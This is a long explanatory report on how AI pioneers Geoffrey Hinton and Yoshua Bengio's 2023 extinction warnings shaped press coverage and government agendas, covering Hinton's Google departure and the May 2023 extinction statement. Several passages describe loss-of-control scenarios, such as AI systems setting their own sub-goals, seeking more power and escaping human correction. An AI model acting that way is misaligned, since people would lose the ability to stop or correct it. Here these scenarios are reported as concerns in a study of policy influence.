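# How AI pioneers who came to fear extinction influenced policy and the press, 2023–2025

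## Who the scientists were and how influence on an agenda is traced

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are computer scientists who helped create deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence (AI). A deep-learning system is a large network of simple connected units, loosely modelled on brain cells, that learns by adjusting its connections as it works through examples. In 2023, after decades of building such systems, both men began to warn that AI could end human civilisation. Journalists called them "godfathers of AI", and politicians and campaigners quoted them. It is less clear how much the two men changed the way governments and the press treated the danger, and how much would have changed without them.

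In this debate, extinction risk means the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a lasting loss of power to machines. One route to either is loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them.

### The careers and the change of mind

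Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, when most of the field thought neural networks were a dead end. "People thought I was just completely crazy," he recalled in *Neural Net Worth*, a 2019 profile in Communications of the ACM. He helped develop backpropagation, a procedure that passes the error in a network's output back through the network so that each connection can change to reduce it. Yann LeCun, who worked in Hinton's laboratory, developed a type of network suited to images. Bengio found a way to represent words as patterns of activity, which let networks handle language better. In 2012 Hinton and two students won ImageNet, a contest in identifying objects in photographs, by a wide margin, and technology companies took notice. By 2019 Hinton was a vice president at Google, LeCun directed AI research at Facebook, and Bengio ran Mila, a research institute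 in Montreal, and advised Microsoft. That March, ACM (2019), the professional society for computing, gave the three men the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest honour.

Neither Hinton nor Bengio then expected AI to match human intelligence soon. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quoted Hinton as saying that it would happen "no sooner than 2070". Bengio thought it was decades to centuries away. Both shortened their estimates sharply in 2023. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers*, Hinton had once thought it could take up to 50 years but now guessed 5 to 20, because of the progress he had seen in the previous five years. Bengio came to the same range, with 90 per cent confidence, and explained how that August in his essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When OpenAI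 released its chatbot ChatGPT, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did, and OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, showed progress in reasoning that he had thought would need new ideas. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

The word "conversion" is only partly right, because what changed most was how soon the scientists expected the danger. Hinton already doubted in 2015 that people could control a cleverer machine. He told The New Yorker that there was "not a good track record of less intelligent things controlling things of greater intelligence", and that he carried on because the prospect of discovery was "too sweet". In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio wrote that the subject had interested him for about a decade. He had also read a draft of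 a 2019 book on the danger and accepted its reasoning, but thought the problem was far off. Headlines simplified this history. In May 2023 the BBC reported that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, and Bengio complained that he had never said so.

### Fame before the warning

Bengio and Hinton were familiar names in the Canadian press well before 2023. The best evidence comes from *Entraîner l'actualité* (Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, 2023), a report on how Canadian newspapers and magazines covered AI from 2012 to 2021. The report used software to count the people and organisations named in 7,244 articles from two French-language papers, *La Presse* and *Le Devoir*, and three English-language publications, the *Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*. Bengio was mentioned 491 times in 344 articles, Hinton 190 times in 117, and LeCun, who worked in the United States,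 24 times in 15. The physicist Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, was the only critic of AI who appeared regularly.

These figures count mentions rather than quotations, and the 344 articles that name Bengio make up just under 5 per cent of the collection. The search terms also returned video game reviews and news about the insurance company iA, so his share of the real AI coverage was presumably higher, though it is hard to say by how much. The report cites an earlier finding that he appeared in 93 per cent of all AI articles in *La Presse*, which cannot be true of this collection, because it holds 2,295 articles from that paper alone.

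Dandurand and colleagues' interviews with 14 journalists help explain the numbers. Reporters went to the people who built AI because they seemed the obvious people to ask, and one freelancer admitted that it was hard to stay critical in front of someone like Bengio. The scientists also had reasons to want AI to succeed. Bengio co-founded a company, Element AI, and became a consultant to the American firm that bought it. Hinton worked for Google. In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (2023), three of the team, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, described such experts as advocates for the technology. If that is right, Hinton and Bengio earned much of their standing with reporters by explaining and promoting AI, and in 2023 they used it to warn about the technology.

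Canada is a special case because both men live there and the federal government had made AI a national project. British reporters relied more on companies. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British media in which a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities.

Hinton and Bengio were not the usual voices on extinction either. For her blog post *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, Nerlich (2023) searched a news database for articles that mentioned both topics. She found more than 2,000 in English since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers, and read the British ones. Before 2023, these repeatedly named Hawking, the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the businessman Elon Musk. She calls Hinton "a new player" in 2023 and does not mention Bengio. The post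 is not a systematic count, but it shows that British readers could have met the idea many times before either man took it up.

### Three people to compare them with

LeCun shares the Turing Award and much of the scientific record with the others, but he did not change his mind. In May 2023 he predicted "a new renaissance for humanity" and rejected the idea that machines would dominate people merely because they were clever, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*. If the award alone drew attention, his reassurance should have received about as much as the others' alarm.

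Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, has been making nearly the same argument as Hinton and Bengio for much longer. In 2014 he signed a newspaper article with Hawking that called dismissing the prospect of highly intelligent machines "potentially our worst mistake in history", and Bengio read a draft of his 2019 book, *Human Compatible*. Russell had the expertise and the message for years, but he had no change of mind to report. Anything that Hinton and Bengio achieved and Russell had not must therefore come from their change of mind, their greater fame or when they spoke.

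Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned of extinction in the same month as Hinton, while selling ChatGPT, the product that had prompted the alarm. Where officials responded to Altman or to ChatGPT, the scientists may have had little influence.

None of the three allows a clean comparison. LeCun worked for Meta, Facebook's parent company, which gave listeners a reason to discount his views, and Russell never won the Turing Award.

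### How an issue reaches an agenda

Research on the press offers one way to describe a famous scientist's influence. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign and asked which issues mattered most. They compared the answers with how much coverage each issue received in the news the voters followed. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.9. McCombs and Shaw concluded that the news media have a strong agenda-setting effect, meaning that they influence which issues people think about, whatever people then conclude. The correlation can't show whether coverage shaped voters' concerns or reflected them, though, since editors also follow their readers. Framing, by contrast, makes some aspects of an issue stand out, as when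 a writer presents AI as a danger to survival rather than a threat to jobs.

The political scientist John Kingdon examined how issues reach a government's agenda in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American health and transport policy. He described three largely separate processes. People come to see conditions as problems, often after a crisis or a striking event. Specialists develop proposals, sometimes for years, without a particular problem in mind. Politics shifts with elections, public mood and campaigns. An issue gets its chance when all three come together in what Kingdon called a policy window. The window soon closes, and it usually takes a persistent advocate to connect an existing proposal to a current problem.

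In Kingdon's account, academics mostly shape the proposals, while prominent politicians decide which subjects get attention. Hinton and Bengio would be exceptions if they changed the agenda itself. A single cause is also unlikely in his account. ChatGPT could have opened the policy window, advocacy groups could have had the proposals ready, and the scientists could have supplied the reason to take the problem seriously.

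### Warnings against the speaker's interest

The usual explanation for why a convert carries more weight than someone like Russell is that people believe a warning more readily when the speaker loses something by giving it. The political scientist Randall Calvert formalized a version of this idea in 1985, with a model of a rational decision maker who has only imperfect advice. Myers (1998) explains in *When biased advice is a good thing* that when a biased adviser makes an unexpected recommendation, the decision maker learns something that a neutral adviser could not have told them.

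Suppose, using invented numbers, that a minister thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a technology is dangerous. A neutral adviser warns in 80 per cent of dangerous cases and 20 per cent of harmless ones, so a warning from this adviser should raise the minister's estimate to about 31 per cent. An enthusiast for the technology warns in only 30 per cent of dangerous cases and 1 per cent of harmless ones, so a warning from the enthusiast should raise the estimate to about 77 per cent. A habitual pessimist warns in 95 per cent of dangerous cases and 80 per cent of harmless ones, so a warning from the pessimist should raise it only to about 12 per cent. Russell's difficulty may have been that officials saw him as a habitual pessimist.

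Hinton fits the role of the enthusiast less well than the headlines implied. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said of speaking freely about safety, in an interview that Fortune (2023) quoted. By his own account, then, he gave the full warning once Google no longer paid him. He was 75 and left partly because of his age, as Brown reported for the MIT Sloan School of Management, and he added that Google had behaved responsibly. That makes him a well-informed retired insider and so a good witness, but not quite an adviser who argues against his own employer. He did risk his reputation, since the danger he described was partly his own work.

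Bengio kept his posts, so the difficulty for him was mainly personal. He wrote that it was painful to suspect that a career he had thought useful might have been destructive, and Time described his first response to ChatGPT as "visceral". A sceptic can answer that such a warning also makes the field look important, because only a very powerful technology could kill everyone. It can also help bring in money, and Bengio's next essay proposed an international network of public-interest AI laboratories. An official therefore could not simply assume that he was speaking against his own interest, though none of this is evidence of bad faith.

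Audiences also may not reason in Calvert's way. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion messages and attitude change*, tested the idea with Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops before coming to support them. Hearing Lynas set out his old beliefs and then refute them persuaded people more than hearing a plain argument for the crops, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, where the researchers did the study. The message worked better because people judged its argument to be stronger, but switching sides did not make Lynas more credible to them. If the same holds for AI, Bengio's long explanation of why he changed his mind should persuade more people than a headline announcing that he had.

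### Four levels of influence

"Influence" can mean anything from being mentioned in a speech to prompting a new law, so it helps to separate four levels. The examples below are invented.

| Level | What officials or journalists do | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | They name the scientist | A minister opens a speech with Hinton's warning, then announces a programme that the cabinet approved a year earlier |
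| Wording | They borrow the scientist's phrase or argument | A party copies a sentence from one of Bengio's essays into its manifesto |
| Formal agenda | They give the issue a place in official business | A parliamentary committee receives a letter from Bengio and adds a day on loss of control to its inquiry into AI and jobs |
| Decision | They do something they would not otherwise have done | A cabinet plans to close an AI testing unit, hears Hinton, and keeps it open; the minutes give his briefing as the reason |

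Mentions are easy to find but prove the least, because politicians like to attach famous names to plans they already have. Influence on a decision is the hardest to prove, because it requires some evidence of what would have happened otherwise, and people rarely write that down. The levels need not come in order, since a private briefing can change a decision without leaving a mention anywhere.

### Six crowded months

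The larger obstacle is timing. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risk, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. News of Hinton's departure from Google came on 1 May, and Altman testified to the US Senate on 16 May. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, followed by Altman.

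The March letter, usually known as the pause letter, shows how hard it is to separate the causes. It was the first big public demand of that spring, and it was organised by an advocacy group, not a scientist. More than a thousand people signed it, including Musk, Russell and Bengio. Bengio has explained that he signed because bad actors could turn such models against democracy, public safety and national security, and because people might lose control of more autonomous systems. Hinton did not sign. He told Lazarus of *The Spectator* that he saw no chance of a pause because China would not stop if the West did. In an April article, published before Hinton spoke publicly about leaving Google, Dandurand and colleagues objected that coverage of the letter dwelt on an alarming future and overshadowed harms that researchers had already documented, such as racism, disinformation and the exploitation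 of workers.

ChatGPT makes influence hardest to trace, because it drew the attention of the public and governments and also changed Bengio's mind. Official concern grew just as the pioneers spoke out, but this is weak evidence that they produced it, since ChatGPT could have prompted both. The events of May are equally hard to separate. A monthly count of news articles cannot distinguish the effect of Hinton's departure from that of Altman's testimony two weeks later, and by the end of the month both men had signed the same one-sentence statement. More specific evidence for or against influence is sometimes available: a dated document that gives a scientist's argument as its reason, an official's account of who changed their mind, or a plan that existed before the scientist spoke.

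## Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023

Hinton's departure from Google became public on Monday 1 May 2023. That Thursday, White House officials met the heads of four AI companies. That week is a good place to test whether a famous scientist's warning can prompt a government to act quickly, and dated documents cover most of it.

### The week of the announcement

Hinton told Google in April that he was resigning, according to the New York Times reporter Cade Metz, who broke the story. Metz interviewed him in the dining room of his Toronto home the week before publication. On Thursday 27 April Hinton spoke by telephone with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and would not say publicly what they had discussed. He gave another long interview to Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review. Heaven met him at his house in north London four days before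 the announcement, according to a Korean translation of the article published by Happist (2023).

The Times ran its story on 1 May, and *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023) describes a meeting with Hinton ten minutes later. The same day, Hinton complained on Twitter that Metz had implied he left Google to criticise it. He wrote that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his denial.

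The complaint was only partly fair. Metz had written that Hinton quit to speak freely about the risks of AI, which is close to Hinton's own version. But Metz also placed Hinton in "a growing chorus of critics" of the companies. Hinton had told Metz that Google was a "proper steward" of the technology until the previous year and was now racing to match Microsoft's chatbot, which readers could easily take as criticism. Republic World (2023) attributed Hinton's departure to the race between Google and Microsoft, then quoted his tweet in full.

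Hinton spoke to the BBC and CNN on Tuesday. On Wednesday he appeared by video at MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference, and on Friday he was on American public television.

### The reasons he gave

Hinton's reasons for leaving included his age and his wish to speak freely, and Google described his departure as a retirement, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

The third reason was that Hinton had changed his mind about machines. ChatGPT contributed, but according to Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine*, the change began with his research on energy use. A human brain runs on about 12 watts, while chatbots need enormous amounts of electricity, so Hinton tried to build a system that worked more like a brain. It used less power but performed worse, and he came to think that the cause was how knowledge spreads. A digital network stores what it knows in the strengths of its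 connections, and identical copies can share those strengths directly, so thousands of copies can each study different material and pool the results. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton compared this to 10,000 people all knowing something as soon as one of them learned it. His brain-like system had to pass on its knowledge slowly, as a teacher does to a student. He "suddenly decided" that he had been wrong to assume, for about 50 years, that the brain was the better design.

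Headlines mostly focused on Hinton's departure and his warning. The BBC and DW paired "quits Google" with a warning. CNN went further with an article by Korn, *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*. Hinton had used the phrase "blow the whistle" himself, but a whistleblower normally exposes an employer's wrongdoing, and he insisted that Google had done nothing wrong. None of the three headlines mentioned his argument about digital intelligence or that he had reached retirement age, so someone who read only the headlines would have pictured a man giving up his career to sound an alarm.

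### How human survival became the lead

In the first story, Metz ordered the dangers by how soon they might arrive, with misinformation already present, a risk to jobs soon, and a risk to humanity "somewhere down the line". Extinction was not the story's main subject. Hinton's worries followed roughly the same order. He expected false photos, videos and text to leave people unable to tell what was true. Chatbots might then replace paralegals, personal assistants and translators. Further off, he feared that systems might learn unexpected behaviour from their data while people let them write and run their own code, and that armies might deploy autonomous weapons. In his best-known line, that it was hard to stop "the bad actors from using it for bad things", he named no particular use.

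Hinton also told Metz that machines might become smarter than people much sooner than he had once assumed. This was a claim about machines' abilities, and extinction is only one possible consequence. Metz's article does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", and it notes that many of Hinton's students and colleagues considered the threat hypothetical.

Lazarus interviewed Hinton the same day, and his article in the 6 May issue of *The Spectator* opened with Hinton's belief that AI could wipe out humanity. Hinton evidently already held this view at the start of the week, but the first story did not lead with it.

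On Tuesday, the emphasis shifted from misuse towards loss of control. When the BBC asked Hinton to explain his remark about bad actors, he described a "nightmare scenario" in which someone like Vladimir Putin let robots set their own sub-goals, and the robots decided that they needed more power. The Independent published a 48-second clip from the interview under the title *AI ‘godfather’ warns of ‘existential risk’ of robotic intelligence after quitting Google*. On CNN, Hinton said that people should worry about "how we stop these things getting control over us".

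By Wednesday, coverage was leading with human survival. Brown reported that Hinton said at EmTech that he was "sounding the alarm" and called AI an "existential threat". Matt O'Brien's Associated Press story that day, carried by Fortune (2023), opened with Hinton's warning that humanity's survival is threatened when "smart things can outsmart us". Hinton told Reuters the same week that he was "in the camp that thinks this is an existential risk", which Fortune (2023) repeated. MIT Technology Review (2023) used his statement that humanity might be "just a passing phase" to promote a recording of the EmTech interview.

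Hinton did say the alarming things that reporters and editors selected, but they tended to leave out his qualifications. He had told the BBC that AI would bring many more benefits than risks in the shorter term, and that he did not think people should stop developing it. He had also told Metz that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. These positions are hard to reconcile, and he admitted to CNN that he had no solution. At the end of May, NPR's Bobby Allyn reported on Connecticut Public (2023) that Hinton was asking politicians to devote equal time and money to guardrails. Hinton could not say what form the controls should take, so an official he persuaded that week would have had almost nothing to put in a bill.

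### What made it news

A resignation gives reporters an event to cover, which a scientist's opinion usually does not. Bengio had already signed the pause letter, and told O'Brien on 3 May that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, had signed a separate letter about the risks with 18 other current and former leaders of a learned society for AI. Neither man had given up a job. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist who advised Google DeepMind, told Toronto Life that Hinton's warning was a "thunderclap" because people rarely see anyone change sides. Clune is well placed to judge the effect on other researchers, but less so the effect on regulators and the public, whom he also mentioned.

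The "godfather" label also helped, since it quickly explained why readers should care about a computer scientist leaving his job. But headlines about "the" godfather of AI were misleading, because they made one side of a disagreement among the field's founders look like the view of its sole founder. The BBC called Bengio "another so-called godfather", and LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, rejected the alarm. Hinton's own university also used the label, presenting his warning in an interview titled *The Godfather in Conversation*.

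Hinton's regret made the story more personal, and the regret described became stronger as other outlets repeated it. Metz had written that "a part of him" regretted his life's work, and quoted Hinton consoling himself that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. The BBC reported that he regretted his work, leaving out "a part of him". Fortune (2023) also left out the phrase on the first day, but kept the consolation.

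Metz ended his article with Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American effort to build the atomic bomb. When people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when something is "technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". "He does not say that anymore," Metz wrote. The comparison portrayed Hinton as a scientist frightened by his own invention and likened AI to nuclear weapons. But Hinton had just told Metz that, unlike with nuclear weapons, nobody can know whether a company or country is developing AI in secret. Later that year he joked about the comparison, asking the Toronto Life writer whether he should get "one of those hats Oppenheimer had".

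By the autumn, Hinton had received more than a thousand interview requests, according to Toronto Life. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) suggests he may now be better known for leaving Google and campaigning than for his science.

### The earlier critics at Google

Other researchers had left Google after raising concerns about AI. Timnit Gebru, who studied the harms of large language models before companies turned them into products, lost her position there in 2020. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of the company's AI ethics team, was forced out in the aftermath. Mitchell told O'Brien she was upset that Hinton had not spoken up during his decade in a position of power there, especially after Gebru's removal. She listed discrimination, hate language and nonconsensual pornography as harms people were already suffering, and said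 Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off".

Hinton had told Metz that he did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. That explains why he kept quiet, but it is a weak answer to Mitchell, because she and Gebru had raised their concerns while they still worked at Google.

A columnist for the IET, the British engineering institution, wrote that many people had assumed Hinton was criticising Google, but that his departure was "not a Timnit Gebru/Margaret Mitchell re-run". This may be part of why his warning spread so widely. Gebru and Mitchell were in dispute with Google, so reporters had to cover the company's side too. Hinton praised Google, so only the technology was left to argue about. Calvert's model of biased advice suggests another reason, since a warning from an enthusiast is more surprising than one from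 a known critic. An audience that reasons like this will tend to overlook people who recognised a problem early, which is harmful if they were right.

Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design ChatGPT uses, objected to the extinction warnings. He ran Cohere, an AI company in which Hinton had invested. Gomez told O'Brien that talk of models getting hold of nuclear weapons was harmful to "real pragmatic policy efforts". Like Altman, he was selling the technology, so his reassurance warrants as much caution as Altman's warnings.

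### The White House meeting of 4 May

News stories that week covered Hinton's warning and the White House meeting together. O'Brien wrote that there were "plenty of signs that governments are listening" and gave the meeting as an example. PBS News Hour's *'Godfather of AI' on dangers technology poses to society* (2023) introduced the resignation as part of a week when concern about AI had resonated in Washington. A reader could reasonably have concluded that Hinton's warning had led to the meeting.

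The preparations began much earlier. Jeff Zients pushed the existing work on AI harder after becoming White House chief of staff in February, according to Axios' *Biden races to come up with AI plan* (2023). On 4 April President Biden discussed AI with his science advisers. Miller's *Biden warns tech execs that they must 'address the risks to society'* (2023) reported him as saying that it remained to be seen whether AI was dangerous, but that companies must make sure their products were safe before releasing them. At another meeting early that month, an aide showed him ChatGPT turning a Supreme Court ruling into a Bruce Springsteen song. Diamond's *From ChatGPT to executive orders* describes officials meeting two or three times a week on AI that spring.

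The invitation fits this earlier work. On 2 May, the day after Metz's story, Axios' *Top AI CEOs will meet at White House* (2023) quoted from it and named the four executives and nine senior officials who would attend. Axios did not give the date of the invitation, so a last-minute decision is possible, but officials are unlikely to have arranged such a meeting in a day. The invitation's wording also points to April. According to Reuters' *Google, Microsoft CEOs called to AI meeting at White House* (2023), it cited Biden's expectation that companies make sure their products are safe before release, as he had told his science advisers four weeks earlier. It also asked for a discussion of "current and near-term" AI development.

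The choice of guests suggests the same priorities. An official told CNN, as Fortune (2023) reported, that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg was absent because the meeting focused on companies leading in AI, especially in consumer products. That criterion suits a discussion of chatbots already on the market much better than one about human extinction.

Afterwards, the White House (2023) listed risks to "safety, security, human and civil rights, privacy, jobs, and democratic values", but mentioned neither extinction nor Hinton. Asher (2023) reported in The Independent that a few weeks earlier the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed when a reporter asked whether AI meant that everyone on Earth would die. At her 4 May briefing she answered two questions about the meeting, and nobody asked about extinction or named Hinton (Rev, 2023).

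Hinton may have affected the tone of Biden's remarks. Biden told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", stronger language than he had used in April. But by then Biden had also had a month of work on ChatGPT. Diamond's account, published in June, credits ChatGPT and Zients with making AI a priority and does not mention Hinton. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had worked in the White House science office until the previous summer, told Diamond that ChatGPT had served to "democratize the fear".

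### Which officials called him, and what came of it

Hinton gained access to governments. Toronto Life lists a call in early May from Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, a dinner with the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and a meeting with about a dozen advisers to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In the United States he spoke to Senators Bernie Sanders and Jon Ossoff, the office of the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and, in July, the White House. He turned down an invitation from a House committee chaired by the Republican Jim Jordan. The magazine seems to have got much of this from Hinton, so it is better evidence of who met him than of what they thought afterwards.

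Hinton's fear for human survival may have got him the meetings, but the reported conversations were often about other dangers, including the nearer problems in Metz's first story. He advised Sunak's team to consider a universal basic income because of the jobs AI would destroy, and discussed penalties for AI-generated disinformation with Sanders.

The departure easily counts as a mention on the four-level scale. The press mentioned it, and Matt Clifford, who chaired Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, told the BBC in a personal capacity that it showed how fast AI was advancing. Journalists borrowed Hinton's wording, but it does not appear in the White House documents on the May meeting.

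There is no good evidence that Hinton's departure put extinction risk on a formal agenda in Washington. Biden met outside experts in San Francisco in June. Fortune (2023) named three guests, all leaders of groups that campaign on technology and its harms, but not Hinton. In July the White House told Hinton about voluntary safety commitments by AI companies "before Congress knew", as he put it. Diamond had already reported in June that officials were working on those commitments with the companies, so telling Hinton looks like a courtesy.

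The European claim is even weaker. Toronto Life writes that after Vestager's call, the Commission added AI safeguards to its General Data Protection Regulation. It appears to confuse that regulation with the AI Act, a separate law that the Commission proposed in 2021 and legislators were negotiating before Hinton left Google.

Canada is the only place where Hinton's departure may have influenced a decision. Trudeau and Hinton talked for two and a half hours over dinner, and Toronto Life writes that the meeting partly informed a voluntary code of conduct the government then issued for technology companies. The code asked companies to manage risks, publish information about their systems and keep humans in charge of them. The magazine does not quote any official saying what Hinton changed. A bill on AI had also been before Parliament since 2022, so the government might well have written much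 the same code without the dinner.

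## The one-sentence extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, four weeks after news broke that Hinton had left Google, the Center for AI Safety published a 22-word statement. Its signatories wanted the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of signatories, and by September the president of the European Commission had quoted the whole sentence to the European Parliament. Neither scientist came up with the idea, so the case is mainly a test of how much influence their signatures had.

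### A sentence that many people could sign

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at Cambridge who had studied under Bengio. Krueger (2023) opened *Facing AI extinction*, a comment piece published in New Scientist that April, with White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre laughing when asked whether AI would kill everyone. He then asked why more experts were not speaking up. Krueger later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he "initiated" the statement in 2023, and that human extinction had long been "a taboo topic" among AI researchers, who feared for their careers.

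The Center for AI Safety hosted the *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), and its director, Dan Hendrycks, explained it to reporters, but it is unclear who settled the final wording. In the preamble, the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. A researcher who worried in private would then know that prominent colleagues worried too.

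Fewer people would have signed the statement if it had included a policy proposal. Hendrycks did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions" because it would dilute the message, as Roose reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), the New York Times story on the statement. He also thought that people "might object to small details" in a longer text, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (2023). The pause letter in March had shown the problem, since Hinton and most people at the leading laboratories had not signed it. Because the new statement proposed no remedy, Hinton could sign it alongside Bengio, who had asked for a pause, and executives who were racing to build the technology.

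The organisers did not explain in the preamble or the press release why they wrote "extinction" rather than "existential risk". The word made the claim narrower but easier to understand, because nobody needs extinction defined. Hendrycks told ABC, in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", which suggests that he wanted plain language.

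The distinction did not last long. Roose's first sentence already described an "existential threat to humanity". Not every signatory meant what the word "extinction" implied. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote on his blog within days that he had paid attention to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, not to that word. The statement also gives no probability, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50.

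### How the organisers used the two names

Roose reported that the organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, including Hinton. It then reached several major AI laboratories, where some employees signed it.

The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that had organised the pause letter, also helped. In late May its president, Max Tegmark, emailed Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, under the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Dario Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. *Doom, Inc* (Brownell, 2023), an investigation for the Canadian business site The Logic, quoted the email, which aimed to "mainstream and legitimize debate about AI's most severe risks". Brena had signed the pause letter, partly because of concerns about jobs and the use of personal data, but he declined this time because he thought the idea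 of AI wiping out humanity had little basis in science.

More than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of publication. The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Time's later profile, *Dan Hendrycks*, put the number of signatories at more than 500.

The order of the names was clearly deliberate. On an archived copy of the list from 31 May, Hinton comes first and Bengio second, followed by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Altman and Amodei. Each name is labelled "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". Altman is in the second group, while Hassabis and Amodei, who both have research backgrounds, are in the first. The Center did not publish a reason for the order, but it evidently wanted readers to see a scientific warning that company leaders had joined. Its press release had the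 heading "Top AI Scientists Warn", named the two Turing Award winners before any executive in its first sentence, and later described them as the two most cited computer scientists.

Russell came 22nd on the list of signatories, so the organisers seem to have valued fame, or a recent change of mind, more than a long record of warning.

### Whom the press credited

Most of the press departed from the Center's presentation. The New York Times credited "industry leaders" in its headline and first sentence, and Roose named three chief executives before Hinton and Bengio. The German broadcaster DW ran the headline *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Fortune named only Altman in its headline, and Australia's ABC credited the "tech world". Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* was the least sympathetic, although the article named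 Hinton before any other signatory.

Two other outlets mentioned scientists in their headlines. The Logic ran *Hinton, Bengio, Altman sign letter warning of ‘risk of extinction’ from AI* (Hemmadi, 2023), which fits Hinton and Bengio's standing in Canada, and AlterNet ran *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*. The other five of the seven headlines credited only industry. Seven headlines are too few to represent the world's press, but some articles elsewhere opened similarly. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded by scientists to warn about nuclear weapons, began with a warning from "industry professionals".

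The most likely explanation is novelty. Hinton had raised his alarm four weeks earlier, but it was unusual for the heads of three leading companies to say that their own product might end humanity. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such fears only in private. The executives had the most obvious interest in the technology, which in Calvert's terms made their warning more surprising than Hinton's, though it was also easier to dismiss as advertising.

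Headlines can't show how much the scientists' names added to the story's credibility. An editor might have ignored a sentence about extinction signed only by Altman and his competitors. But most of these headlines would have made readers think the statement came from technology companies. Some headlines about later warnings featured the scientists instead. When campaigners issued a statement in October 2025 on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, The Daily Beast's headline was *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*.

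### What officials did with the sentence

On the day the statement was published, a reporter asked White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre about it. She would not say whether President Biden also believed that AI could lead to extinction. She called AI "one of the most powerful technologies that we see currently in our time" and said that the administration took the risks seriously, according to Stokols and Egan (2023), in *AI will kill us all — the WH press shop first*, a POLITICO newsletter. Two months earlier, she had laughed at much the same question. Her tone had changed slightly, but the statement is only one possible cause, since Biden had met the heads of the leading AI companies in the meantime.

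Jean-Pierre did not credit anyone for the warning, and Stokols and Egan attributed it to "prominent industry officials". They reported no new policy in response, and the measures they listed, such as an updated plan for AI research, came before the statement. Another White House spokeswoman told them the administration was concerned about fake videos and images. Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was more receptive.

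António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, took up the warning on 12 June. According to the UN's text, *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023), he told reporters that alarm bells over generative AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it", and that these "scientists and experts have called on the world to act". He treated developers and scientists as one group and named no person or company. He also said the experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had made the weaker claim that the two risks deserved similar priority.

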